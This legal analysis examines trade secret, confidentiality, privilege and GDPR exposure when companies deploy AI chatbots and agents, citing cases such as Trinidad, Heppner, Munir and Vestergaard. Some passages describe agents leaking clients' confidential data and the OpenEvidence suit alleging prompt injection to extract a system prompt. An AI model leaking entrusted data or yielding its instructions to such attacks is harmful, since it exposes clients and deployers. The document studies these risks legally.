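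The judge relied on a sentence from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that if an owner discloses a trade secret to others who have no obligation to keep it confidential, "his property right is extinguished". Monsanto had given pesticide test data to the Environmental Protection Agency and argued that the government would be taking its property if the agency published the data or used them to assess a competitor's product. For data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, a statute promised that the agency would keep designated trade secrets confidential, and the Court held that breaking this promise could require compensation. Monsanto had no such right for similar data it gave the agency before or after that period, because the same promise did not cover them.

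*Trinidad* does not bind other courts, and it is a weak precedent for a well-represented company with a real secret. The judge called it "highly improbable" that a user had made great improvements to ChatGPT by chatting with it, and noted that other courts had dismissed similar suits by Trinidad as frivolous. Trinidad had also published some of her work online, which would weaken any trade secret claim. Because she mentioned no measures to protect secrecy in her complaint, the judge did not have to decide whether particular measures were enough, or whether it would matter if a user had switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations.

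IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* reads *Trinidad* more broadly. It combines the case with *United States v. Heppner*, a ruling on legal privilege, and concludes that entering a secret into a public AI service without safeguards is legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world. This seems too strong, because the only recipient in *Trinidad* was OpenAI, which was also the defendant. Suppose a thief steals a formula from a company's safe, and an employee had once pasted the same formula into a chatbot. Competitors still don't know the formula, and one employee's mistake doesn't prove that the company's measures were unreasonable. But the sentence from *Ruckelshaus*, read literally, would let the thief argue that the formula was no longer a trade secret. A cautious company should assume that some court may accept that argument.

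### Consumer terms, enterprise terms and in-house systems

A company can use AI through consumer accounts, buy a service on enterprise terms, or run a model on computers it controls. Trade secret protection is hardest to defend with consumer accounts, because their terms commonly let the provider train on what users enter unless they opt out, and some let the provider's staff read conversations. A court that follows *Trinidad* would probably find that the provider has no obligation to keep the secret.

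Employees often use their own consumer AI accounts for work without the company having chosen this. IPWatchdog warns that an employee who accepts consumer terms can unknowingly bind the employer to them. This is doubtful if the employee had no authority to make contracts, but the provider has received the text either way. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, notes that Samsung banned ChatGPT in 2023 after its engineers had uploaded proprietary source code. The ban could protect later code, but a court would judge the uploaded code by the measures Samsung had in place when the engineers uploaded it. The firm also describes *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, in which a company sued a former salesperson who had recorded confidential meetings with an AI transcription tool and still had access to the recordings after losing the job. On an employee's last day, an employer can close an account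 it manages, but it may not know about a private one.

Enterprise terms can add an express promise of confidentiality. Anthropic's business terms, for example, forbid it to train on customers' data or disclose the data to third parties, according to IPWatchdog. Qualifying customers can also get an agreement under which Anthropic stores no inputs or outputs, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Whether such terms count as a reasonable measure is still an open question. IPWatchdog argues that the law supports treating them as one, because they work much like a confidentiality agreement with a consultant or supplier and independent auditors check the accompanying security controls.

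The older cases favour this view. Rockwell gave its drawings to machine shops under confidentiality agreements and let them keep copies for years, yet the court still sent its case back for a jury to decide. An AI provider that deletes a customer's text after processing it keeps less than those shops did. *Ruckelshaus* also supports the customer's position, since an enterprise contract resembles the promise that protected Monsanto's data between 1972 and 1978. If entering a secret into any outside service ended its protection, companies would already have lost protection for the secrets they store with email and cloud providers.

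An opponent can still point to gaps in the contract. Even a provider that promises to retain nothing usually keeps some material to detect abuse, and IPWatchdog expects defendants to raise this. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that many AI tools pass prompts through other companies' systems. It recommends terms that forbid training on the customer's data, restrict human review, impose a duty of confidentiality and give the customer deletion and audit rights. Rockwell also considered machine shops' ethical standards before hiring them, and no shop had ever abused its trust. A deployer can check a provider's security record in the same way, and would find it hard to justify choosing one that had recently left millions of files exposed.

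The arguments for enterprise terms seem stronger, but only on the question of whether the deployer could safely give its secret to the provider. The contract doesn't stop the deployer's own agent from emailing the secret to a customer, or from pasting it into a search engine run by a company that has signed nothing. IPWatchdog itself says an enterprise licence alone is unlikely to be enough. It expects courts to look at who had access to the system, what information company policy allowed employees to enter, and whether the company trained them. For agents, a court would also have reason to ask what the software could open and where it could send information. Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident and advises companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical limitations.

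Running an AI system in-house avoids sharing the secret with an outside provider, because the secret stays with employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. IPWatchdog regards this as strong protection but notes that many companies cannot afford it. An in-house agent with an email account can still send a formula to the wrong person as easily as any other agent, and a model that a company trains on its own secrets may repeat them to employees who are not authorised to see them. A court could reasonably find that a small manufacturer with enterprise terms and tight access limits had done more to protect its secrets than a large one whose in-house agent could open everything.

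### When the agent leaks the deployer's own secret

Suppose a paint maker's AI agent attaches a confidential formula to a price quotation for one customer. The formula remains a trade secret if the paint maker's measures to protect it were reasonable and competitors still don't know it. The leak doesn't settle either point, because reasonable measures sometimes fail and one customer's knowledge doesn't make a formula generally known among paint makers. If the customer has reason to know that the attachment was a mistake, it may not be free to use the formula.

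The paint maker's opponent would probably cite *Ruckelshaus*, since the customer had no obligation to keep the formula confidential. But Monsanto and Trinidad had both handed over their information deliberately, and the paint maker never decided to give its formula to anyone. The opponent could answer that the paint maker did decide to give an agent both the formula and an email account, with no check on what the agent sent. The question would then be whether that decision was reasonable, which under *Rockwell* depends on what a check would have cost and how much it would have helped.

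Publication is more dangerous than a misdirected email. If the agent puts the formula in a public repository and competitors copy it, the formula is no longer secret, however careful the paint maker was. But in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court wrote that a secret published on the internet is not necessarily lost if the publication is so obscure, brief or limited that the relevant people never learn of it. This did not help the owner in that case, because hundreds of websites had already spread its code. Information in some of the 13,000 screenshots that agents left in public repositories may still be a trade secret if no competitor found it in time.

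A leak inside the company usually doesn't end trade secret protection, because employees generally owe their employer a duty of confidence. But if the agent shows the formula to the whole sales department and the company changes nothing, a future defendant can use the incident as evidence that the company knew about a cheap precaution and didn't take it.

### When the agent leaks a secret held for someone else

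If the formula belongs to a client, the deployer has no right of its own to lose, but the client will ask whether the disclosure was misappropriation. The American statute's requirement that the defendant "knew or had reason to know" refers to how the defendant got the secret, namely whether it came with a duty of secrecy. The defendant need not have noticed the leak to meet this requirement, so the deployer cannot rely on it merely because nobody there knew what the agent was doing.

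The accountancy firm whose agent emailed one client's production costs to another easily meets that condition. It received the figures under a duty of confidence and knew this when the email went out. The firm can't avoid this by showing that no employee saw the email. Its better argument is that "disclosure" means choosing to reveal something, and that a software error is an accident for which the client should sue in contract or negligence instead. The client could reply that the statute requires knowledge about the source of the secret but doesn't require the disclosure to be deliberate. The text seems to favour the client, but the result is hard to predict. Nealon describes court guidance on liability for such incidents as uncertain.

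Under Article 4(3) of the European directive, by contrast, a disclosure without the owner's consent is unlawful if it breaches a confidentiality agreement or any other duty not to disclose, whether or not the person knew about it. The client could therefore seek an injunction against the accountants even if they hadn't known about the leak. For damages, however, Article 14 requires that the infringer knew or ought to have known that it was engaging in an unlawful disclosure. A firm's ignorance of what its agent was doing can therefore protect it from damages, but only if the ignorance was excusable. If the firm had never looked at the agent's sent mail, a court may well decide that it ought to have known.

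Under both laws, the client also has to show that it took reasonable measures itself. Giving the figures to its accountants should not count against it, because *Rockwell* accepted that owners often have to share secrets with outsiders for a particular purpose. The client's position is weaker if it knew that the accountants were using consumer chatbots and didn't object.

A deployer can also misappropriate a client's secret without disclosing it to anyone, because the American and European rules both cover unauthorised use. Suppose the accountants' agent retains the first client's production costs and draws on them when it advises a competitor on prices. The competitor gets a better price list without ever seeing the figures. On 3 November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit revived a suit by SS&C Technologies against a rival financial technology company, Arcesium. Brachmann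 (2026), in *Second Circuit Follows Third Circuit in Applying Broad 'Use' Definition*, reports that the court interpreted "use" broadly, and Toren (2026), in *Second Circuit Clarifies DTSA Pleading Standards*, adds that it gave guidance on the definition of a trade secret. The Third Circuit had already held in *Oakwood Laboratories v. Thanoo* (2021) that use includes any way of exploiting a secret for commercial advantage, such as speeding up research. Under that definition, the accountants' agent has probably used the first client's costs.

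Knowledge is harder to prove when the defendant is a company that received someone else's secret. xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging xAI employees to take confidential information with them when they changed jobs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time in June 2026, holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Part of the case concerned a slide marked "confidential" that an xAI engineer allegedly showed or read to OpenAI's staff. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, the label did not establish that OpenAI had reason to know it was seeing xAI's trade secrets, because innocent explanations were equally plausible.

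A company that receives a stray file from another firm's agent could make a similar argument, and so could a deployer whose agent retrieves a document from someone else's website. The argument would be weaker for a document headed "trade secret of" a named competitor. It would not help the accountants, because they knew whose figures they had.

### Secrets that outsiders extract or work out

Outsiders can also get a secret by questioning an AI system. Many deployers and providers give their systems a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had stolen a trade secret by using prompt injection to make the service reveal its system prompt. It also alleged that someone at Pathway had posed as a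 medical professional to get access.

The suit did not settle whether extracting a system prompt in this way is misappropriation. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and in July 2026 Ropes & Gray still described the treatment of such prompts as an open question.

OpenEvidence had good arguments. The American statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, so a court could have found improper means from the alleged false identity alone, without ruling on prompt injection. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit had also held in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) that using a bot to copy huge numbers of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could lawfully look up a single quote.

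Pathway could have replied that questioning a product is reverse engineering, which the American statute expressly permits. The European directive likewise allows people to observe, study and test a product that is available to the public. The case might also have depended on whether the claimant had taken reasonable measures to keep its instructions secret, because a court may doubt that they are secret if anyone can extract them with a clever enough prompt. A deployer can avoid this dispute by keeping valuable information out of system prompts.

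AI could also reduce trade secret protection without any leak. Under American federal law, information is not a trade secret if competitors can readily ascertain it by proper means, and AI systems make it much easier to search patents, compare products and piece together scattered facts. IPWatchdog reports that some commentators predict most trade secrets will lose protection for this reason. It had found no decision directly on this point by April 2026, but expects courts to treat what an AI system finds in public sources like what a person finds in a trade journal. It also mentions the argument that losing protection in this way would be good, because information that anyone can easily assemble from public sources does not deserve it.

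The prediction seems right about a minority of secrets, because an AI system can work out only what public information implies. A list of likely customers compiled from trade directories is vulnerable, and so is a recipe that a patient chemist could deduce from the product. A rival's bid price, a plan to close a factory and the results of unpublished experiments are much safer, because reasoning about public sources cannot reliably produce them. Rockwell believed that nobody could discover how to make its parts by inspecting them, since the drawings specified alloys, tolerances and methods that were not apparent from the part. An AI system might suggest a plausible alloy, but a competitor would still have to make the part and test it. As AI systems get better at scientific work, more processes will become vulnerable.

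It will be difficult to prove in court that a chatbot made a secret readily ascertainable. A defendant could type a description of the secret into a chatbot and present its answer as proof. But the description may have given away the answer, or the model may be newer than the alleged theft. The model may also have learned the secret from a leak, in which case its answer is not evidence of what competitors could have worked out by proper means. A fairer test would use a model that was available at the time of the alleged theft and questions from someone who had never seen the secret. The tester would also have to record the failed attempts, because one correct formula among 500 wrong ones is of little use to a competitor who can't identify it.

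Cheaper reverse engineering may also raise the standard for reasonable measures. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) describes a possible "arms race" in which owners must keep improving their protection and risk over-investing in it. *Rockwell* limits this somewhat, because it never requires a precaution that costs more than it is worth. But under the same test, a precaution that was too expensive in 1991 may be required now that software can do it cheaply. Tracking tens of thousands of paper copies would have been very expensive for Rockwell, whereas a company can often log every file its agent opens for very little.

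## Keeping the confidences of clients and business partners

If the accountants' client loses its trade secret claim over the misdirected folder, it may still win a claim for breach of confidence. American courts have developed this general claim less than English courts have, so clients in the United States rely mostly on contracts, professional duties and trade secret law.

### When a disclosure breaches confidence

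The English test comes from a dispute about a moped. In 1967 a designer named Coco spent about three months helping the manufacturer A.N. Clark to prepare his moped for production, and gave the company drawings and a list of possible suppliers. The company broke off the talks, brought out its own moped with a piston that Coco had designed, and was soon selling about 200 a week. The two sides had never agreed a contract, so the judge, Megarry (1969), in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, had to set out what a claimant must normally prove without one:

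- The information has "the necessary quality of confidence about it".
- The claimant gave it to the defendant in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence.
- The defendant used it without authority, to the claimant's detriment.

The accountants' client could easily show that its folder was confidential and that the firm had an obligation to keep it so. Public knowledge is not confidential, but Megarry accepted that something new can be, even if its maker built it entirely from public materials. The obligation arises if a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence. A business that received the information for a shared commercial purpose will struggle to deny that it was.

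It is harder to say whether a leak counts as "use". In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers had installed malware on a retailer's tills and taken customers' details. The High Court struck out the claim for breach of confidence because the retailer had not itself misused or disclosed anything, and held that the duty of confidence does not include a duty to keep data secure. A deployer can rely on *Warren* if hackers steal files from its agent, but not if the agent emails the files to the wrong client, because the deployer's own system has then disclosed them. Prompt injection falls between these two cases because the attacker causes the disclosure but the deployer's agent carries it out, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

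### What the deployer has to know

A deployer that did not know what its agent was doing may look for a defence in *Vestergaard Frandsen A/S v Bestnet Europe Limited* (Neuberger, 2013). Vestergaard made bednets that stayed poisonous to mosquitoes after repeated washing. Trine Sig, one of its sales managers, left in 2004 to start a competing business with a colleague. A consultant who had worked for Vestergaard developed their new net using Vestergaard's trade secrets. Sig had never seen those secrets and did not know that the consultant had used them.

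The Supreme Court unanimously held that Sig was not liable. Neuberger reasoned that breach of confidence depends ultimately on conscience, so a recipient is liable only if they have agreed, or know, that the information is confidential. Someone who only helps another person to misuse it must normally know about the misuse to be liable. This includes "blind-eye knowledge", which roughly means dishonestly avoiding the truth, but not merely taking a risk. Tomlinson (2013), in *Case Law Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet Europe*, reads the judgment as agreeing with earlier authority that careless, naive or stupid behaviour is not enough.

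None of this helps the accountants much, because they received the folder and knew that it was confidential. Neuberger distinguished Sig's position from that of the company in *Seager v Copydex* (1967). The company had listened to an inventor's idea for a carpet grip and later patented the same design, honestly believing the design was its own. It was still liable, because it had received the idea in confidence and its state of mind when it used the idea was irrelevant. On that reasoning, the accountants could be liable even if they don't know that the agent has emailed the folder to someone, as long as they knew the folder was confidential when they received it.

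The firm might reply that only the agent used the information. It could cite *Kieran Corrigan & Co Ltd v Bashir Timol* (Snowden, 2024), a Court of Appeal judgment about a company director who attended a meeting where an outside adviser explained a tax scheme in confidence. Two colleagues used the adviser's information to develop a similar scheme, and the director approved its marketing. The trial judge found that he had not drawn on the information himself or realised that his colleagues had. The Court of Appeal agreed that on those findings he was not directly liable, because a defendant must both receive and use the information. Snowden doubted that "the independent actions of others" could normally affect a person's conscience.

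But an AI agent is not another person in law, so if its act is not attributed to the firm, it cannot be attributed to anyone. The company in *Timol* was liable too, and a court ordered it and the two colleagues to pay £3.48 million. The case therefore seems to protect individual managers who approved the purchase of an agent more than the firm that deployed it. Managers can lose even that protection. After the trial, it emerged that colleagues had copied the director into emails about the adviser's complaint, and the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. According to Cooley's *Director Personally Liable for Breach of Confidence*, the court then held him personally liable. A manager who receives complaints about an agent should expect a court to examine how they responded.

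*Vestergaard* is more useful to a deployer whose agent picks up information that nobody entrusted to it, such as another company's files. If the deployer honestly doesn't know that it has the information, it probably owes no damages for that period. Once someone tells it, or it realises, it must respect the confidence, and a court can grant an injunction to enforce that duty. A deployer that switches off its agent's logs to avoid finding out risks a finding of blind-eye knowledge.

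### Promises of secrecy and promises of care

A contract can make the deployer's state of mind irrelevant altogether. Business partners usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, and a clause that promises secrecy outright might read:

> The Recipient shall keep the Confidential Information secret and shall not disclose it to any person without the Discloser's written consent.

If the accountants signed this, their client has to prove only that the clause covered the folder and that the firm disclosed it. The firm would have broken the contract however carefully it had chosen and supervised the agent. A clause that promises care might read:

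> The Recipient shall use reasonable care, and at least as much care as it uses for its own confidential information, to prevent unauthorised disclosure of the Confidential Information.

Under this clause, the accountants could win the case with evidence of that care. They may still lose if they protected their own information more carefully than their clients', for example by keeping the agent out of the firm's payroll records but letting it open every client's.

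Even an outright promise covers only the information it describes. Sig had promised to "keep absolutely confidential" anything she learned in her job, but she had never learned the secrets at issue. Vestergaard also failed to persuade the courts to imply a term making her liable without knowledge. In the Court of Appeal, Jacob saw no business reason for such a harsh term. A client who wants an outright promise from a business partner should therefore write it into the contract.

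English law is stricter with some professionals. In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), the House of Lords treated accountants who had worked on a client's litigation like solicitors. It said their duty was to keep the client's information confidential, "not merely to take all reasonable steps to do so". A firm of solicitors therefore can't assume that careful supervision of its AI agent is a defence, even if its engagement letter contains no outright promise of confidentiality.

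Before giving an agent a partner's documents, a deployer also has to check who may see them under the confidentiality agreement. Many agreements permit disclosure to employees and professional advisers who need the information, and an AI provider is neither. Uploading a document could therefore be a breach even if the provider shares it with no one. Enterprise terms with the provider help if the agreement permits disclosure to service providers bound by similar duties. A deployer could also breach a clause requiring it to return or destroy everything at the end of the project, because the agent's logs and stored notes may contain copies.

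A client who proves a breach still has to prove that it caused a loss. In *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920), a client's letter to his accountant defamed two officers of a company, and the accountant's partner carelessly left it at the company's office. The officers learned of the letter and sued the client, who then tried to recover the damages from the accountant. The House of Lords awarded the client only nominal damages.

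### Lawyers and reasonable efforts

American rules for lawyers resemble the promise of care. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form. Model Rule 1.6(c) requires a lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure of information about a client's case. Under the ABA's commentary, lawyers should consider how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without further safeguards, what those safeguards would cost and whether they would interfere with the work. This is close to the test in *Rockwell*. A lawyer who made reasonable efforts does not break the rule if information leaks anyway. However, the rule governs only professional discipline, and a lawyer who satisfies it may still owe the client damages under a contract.

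Adams (2024) explains that Rule 1.6 requires the client's informed consent to deliberate disclosure unless the work itself impliedly authorises it. A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a chatbot discloses it deliberately, so choosing the chatbot with care may not be enough.

The ABA addressed this in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It was most concerned about "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users enter and may repeat one client's information in work for another. Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* quotes the ABA committee's warning that this could happen "even if the tool is used exclusively by lawyers at the same firm". The opinion therefore requires lawyers to get informed consent before entering client information into such a tool. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that boilerplate consent in an engagement letter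 is not adequate. Lawyers also have to read and understand the terms of any generative AI tool they use, according to Adams.

Business Law Today presents consent as a recommendation for generative AI tools in general, but the committee's reasoning depends on the tool learning from its users. A service that doesn't train on inputs mostly avoids the problem. An agent that keeps notes from one client's case and uses them in the next creates the same problem, whatever the provider's training policy. The opinion is advisory and predates the widespread use of agents that send email, but Rule 1.6(c) applies to a misdirected email whether a lawyer or an agent sent it.

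### *Munir* and the public domain

The Upper Tribunal gave British lawyers a much blunter warning in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), also known as *Munir*. It had summoned two immigration lawyers to explain why their papers cited cases that did not exist or had the wrong citations. One of them, Tahir Mohammed, told the judges that he had also put emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording and uploaded Home Office decision letters for summaries.

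The judges responded that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain", and so breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the right to withhold certain legal communications from a court or an opponent. They added that such conduct might justify referring the lawyer to their regulator and should in any event be reported to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. They recommended "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot instead.

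Neither case's outcome depended on these remarks. The Upper Tribunal had to decide whether to refer the lawyers to their regulators over the false citations. It did not refer Mohammed, who had already reported himself. It referred the other lawyer, Zubair Rasheed, for the citations and for failing to supervise his brother, who had drafted the document. Nobody argued that documents in ChatGPT remain confidential, and Mohammed had conceded that his uploads were a data breach. The remarks are therefore obiter dicta, which other courts need not follow. But the judges repeated them in the summary that opens the decision, so a regulator is likely to take them seriously.

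The technical description is wrong. Open-source software has code that anyone may inspect and reuse, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot is open-source. A law firm could run an open-source model on its own computers without sending a document to anyone. The judges probably meant to distinguish services on consumer terms from those on enterprise terms. But Copilot also has a consumer version, so a solicitor who relies on the brand name could choose the wrong product.

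Entering a document into ChatGPT does not by itself put it in the public domain. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, about a former intelligence officer's memoirs, Lord Goff explained that information enters the public domain when it is so generally accessible that nobody can regard it as confidential. A document in a ChatGPT conversation goes to OpenAI, where some staff may be able to read it, but the public can't look it up. It may become public later, through a model's output or a leak like the one at 302.ai. In 2025, some ChatGPT conversations appeared in search results after their users had chosen to make them discoverable.

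The tribunal's reasoning would also harm the clients it was meant to protect. If uploading an asylum seeker's letter put it in the public domain, a newspaper that obtained the letter another way could argue that it was no longer confidential. The lawyer's breach doesn't depend on publication. Giving the letter to one company without the client's permission is probably enough.

The remark about privilege is weaker still. The Home Office, the clients' opponent, wrote the decision letters, so they were probably never privileged. The emails to clients may well have been privileged, but privilege belongs to the client rather than the lawyer. In *Gotha City v Sotheby's* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that sharing a privileged document with one outsider in confidence does not waive the privilege against everyone else. The Upper Tribunal did not consider whether ChatGPT's terms create that kind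 of confidence.

### *Heppner* and the rulings on the other side

In the best-known American ruling on AI and privilege, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read documents a defendant had prepared with the chatbot Claude. Heppner, a former executive charged with defrauding investors, used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. He drew on information from his lawyers and later shared the documents with them, but they had not asked him to use Claude. The FBI seized the documents when it arrested him.

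Commentators have paid most attention to the privacy policy. Anthropic's policy allowed it to train Claude on users' conversations and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators, so Judge Rakoff found that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. But Rakoff had already rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer, which "alone disposes" of it. He also found, with less certainty, that Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* describes these as three independent grounds. American courts generally treat every independent ground as part of the decision, and that would include the finding on the privacy policy. Even so, Heppner would still have lost this claim if Anthropic had promised him complete secrecy.

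A footnote in the opinion matters more to deployers. Heppner's lawyers had suggested in passing that the documents contained information they had given him. That information may have been privileged before it reached Claude, so the fact that Claude is not a lawyer did not settle the question. Rakoff replied that Heppner had waived any such privilege by sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by telling any other third party. If a deployer's employee pastes a client's legal advice into a consumer chatbot, the client's opponent will probably cite this footnote. The client could answer that Heppner waived his own privilege, whereas the employee had no right to waive the client's.

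Lawfare criticises the judge for treating the privacy policy as decisive. Law firms store privileged documents with cloud companies without waiving privilege, provided the company takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The criticism seems right about the clause allowing disclosure to the authorities, since email and storage companies commonly reserve a similar right. Permission to train a model on the text is a better reason to doubt confidentiality, but Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* points out that the court did not consider whether a user can opt out.

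Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a professional assisting them, and privilege might then have covered the conversations. The decision did not depend on that remark. McGuireWoods notes that the opinion does not address secure enterprise AI that a client uses at a lawyer's direction.

A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Warner was suing an employer without a lawyer, and the employer demanded records of Warner's use of AI tools. The judge refused to order disclosure, relying on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the ruling with *Heppner* for that reason. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California had also applied the doctrine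 to prompts that lawyers wrote to test ChatGPT before a lawsuit.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Sharing a communication with almost any outsider can waive attorney-client privilege, but work product normally loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to. An AI provider is an outsider but not usually an opponent. Warner was also preparing the case alone, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without their direction. The judges do seem to disagree about what an AI system is. The Michigan judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, while the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends *Heppner* on the ground that a user of such a system is talking to someone else.

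*Warner* does not give a deployer permission to upload a client's documents. Work product protection can keep an opponent from seeing what a lawyer typed into a chatbot, but the lawyer may still have broken Rule 1.6 by typing it.

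## Meeting the security duties for personal data

An asylum seeker's letter contains personal data as well as confidences, so a lawyer who puts it into ChatGPT also has duties under data protection law, both to the asylum seeker and to any relatives and witnesses the letter names. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, they can all claim compensation under the GDPR or its UK version. The organisation that held their data then has to prove that its security was adequate, whereas in the United States the claimant usually has to prove that it was inadequate.

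### What the GDPR requires

Under the GDPR's basic security duty, which Article 5(1)(f) calls "integrity and confidentiality", a controller must protect personal data against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it does so.

Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means the controller has to build safeguards into its processing, both when it chooses its methods and while it uses them. The safeguards should limit the data to what the purpose requires. Suppose the accountants want an agent to email finished tax returns to clients. The agent needs the returns and the clients' email addresses, but not the payrolls. If the firm connects it to every folder because that is quicker to set up, the firm may break Article 25 before the agent discloses anything.

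Article 32 requires controllers and processors to provide a level of security "appropriate to the risk". They have to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and the state of the art. The article mentions encryption, for example, and regular tests of whether the measures work. This weighing resembles the test in *Rockwell*, except that Rockwell was protecting its own drawings and would have borne the loss itself. Article 32 concerns harm to the people the data describe, so a deployer can't skip a precaution just because a leak would do the deployer little harm.

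Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from an infringement, which covers distress as well as financial loss. A controller or processor avoids liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any of them. An employee whose salary leaked could therefore claim the full amount from the accountants, who would then have to seek a contribution from their AI provider, subject to any liability cap in the contract.

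Regulators can also impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 25 and 32. Both figures double for breaches of the principles in Article 5.

### Controllers, processors and the services an agent calls

The ICO, the UK regulator, states in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. An agent therefore can't be a controller or a processor. The controller is normally the deployer that sets the agent's task and decides what it can access.

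It is less clear whether the companies behind the outside services are controllers or processors. The ICO lists this uncertainty among the new risks of agentic AI but does not assign the roles, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that they may be hardest to settle where several vendors supply parts of the same system. The definition of a controller still resolves many cases, because it depends on who actually decides why and how personal data is processed, whatever the contract calls each company.

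Suppose the accountants' agent prepares a payroll report. The company that supplies the language model handles the text only on the firm's instructions, under enterprise terms, so it is a processor. The company that hosts the firm's email is also a processor. The agent then types an employee's name and job title into a public search engine to check a spelling. The search company decides for itself what to do with queries, so it is probably a separate controller, and the accountants have given it personal data. They need a lawful basis for that disclosure, and checking a spelling is a weak justification. A model provider can also become a controller if it trains on the text for its own purposes.

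Article 28 requires a contract with certain terms for every processor. An agent that can choose new services mid-task may pick one the firm has no contract with. The blog Cyberwerksuite raises this problem in a post on the Spanish regulator, which has also published a list of protective measures for agents. The post reports that, in the regulator's view, the deployer is usually the controller, and outside services are processors or, in some configurations, controllers in their own right.

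If the accountants only run the payroll as their client instructs, the client is the controller and they are its processor. They then need the client's authorisation before bringing in an AI provider as a further processor. They owe the security duty in Article 32 whether they are controllers or processors.

The ICO's examples of poorly implemented agents include those connected to databases they don't need and those that nobody can monitor or stop. The ICO also says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Its report is not binding, and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the ICO expressly says the report is not guidance. But these points follow closely from Articles 5, 25 and 32, so a deployer should expect questions about them after a leak.

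### Proving that security was adequate

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system and published personal data from it. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, known as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how to apply the GDPR. The Court of Justice answered in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023).

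The Court held that a leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires protection appropriate to the risk, which implies that some risk will remain. It also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach proved they were not.

However, the controller has to prove that its security was adequate, even when a victim sues for compensation. The Court relied on the wording of Articles 5, 24 and 32, and added that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had the burden of proof. VB, for example, had no way to inspect the agency's computers.

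A national court must then assess the evidence in two stages. It first identifies the risks of a breach and how serious the consequences could be. It then decides whether the controller's measures suited those risks, examining how the controller applied the measures and what effect they had in practice. The accountants would struggle to meet this standard if they had only a written rule against emailing client folders to strangers. They would need to show what enforced the rule, such as a setting that blocked unapproved addresses. A favourable expert report isn't automatically enough, and a court can't insist on one in every case.

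The agency also argued that it was not liable because criminals had carried out the attack. The Court replied that an attack by outsiders does not excuse a controller whose own failings made it possible. To escape liability, the controller has to prove that no breach of its duties caused the damage. A deployer whose agent follows a planted instruction is in much the same position and will have to show how it guarded against prompt injection, now a well-known attack.

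The Court accepted that fear of future misuse can count as damage if the national court finds the fear well founded. The claimant has to prove this damage.

A month later, the Court decided a case closer to the accountants' misdirected email. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), staff at a German electronics shop mistakenly gave one customer's purchase and credit documents to another customer. The staff recovered the documents, which showed the buyer's address, income and bank details, within about half an hour. The Court held that the mistake did not by itself prove that the shop's measures were inadequate. It also held that the buyer could not claim for a purely hypothetical fear if the other customer had never learned what the documents said. If the recipient of the accountants' email deleted it unread, the employees' claims would probably fail for the same reason.

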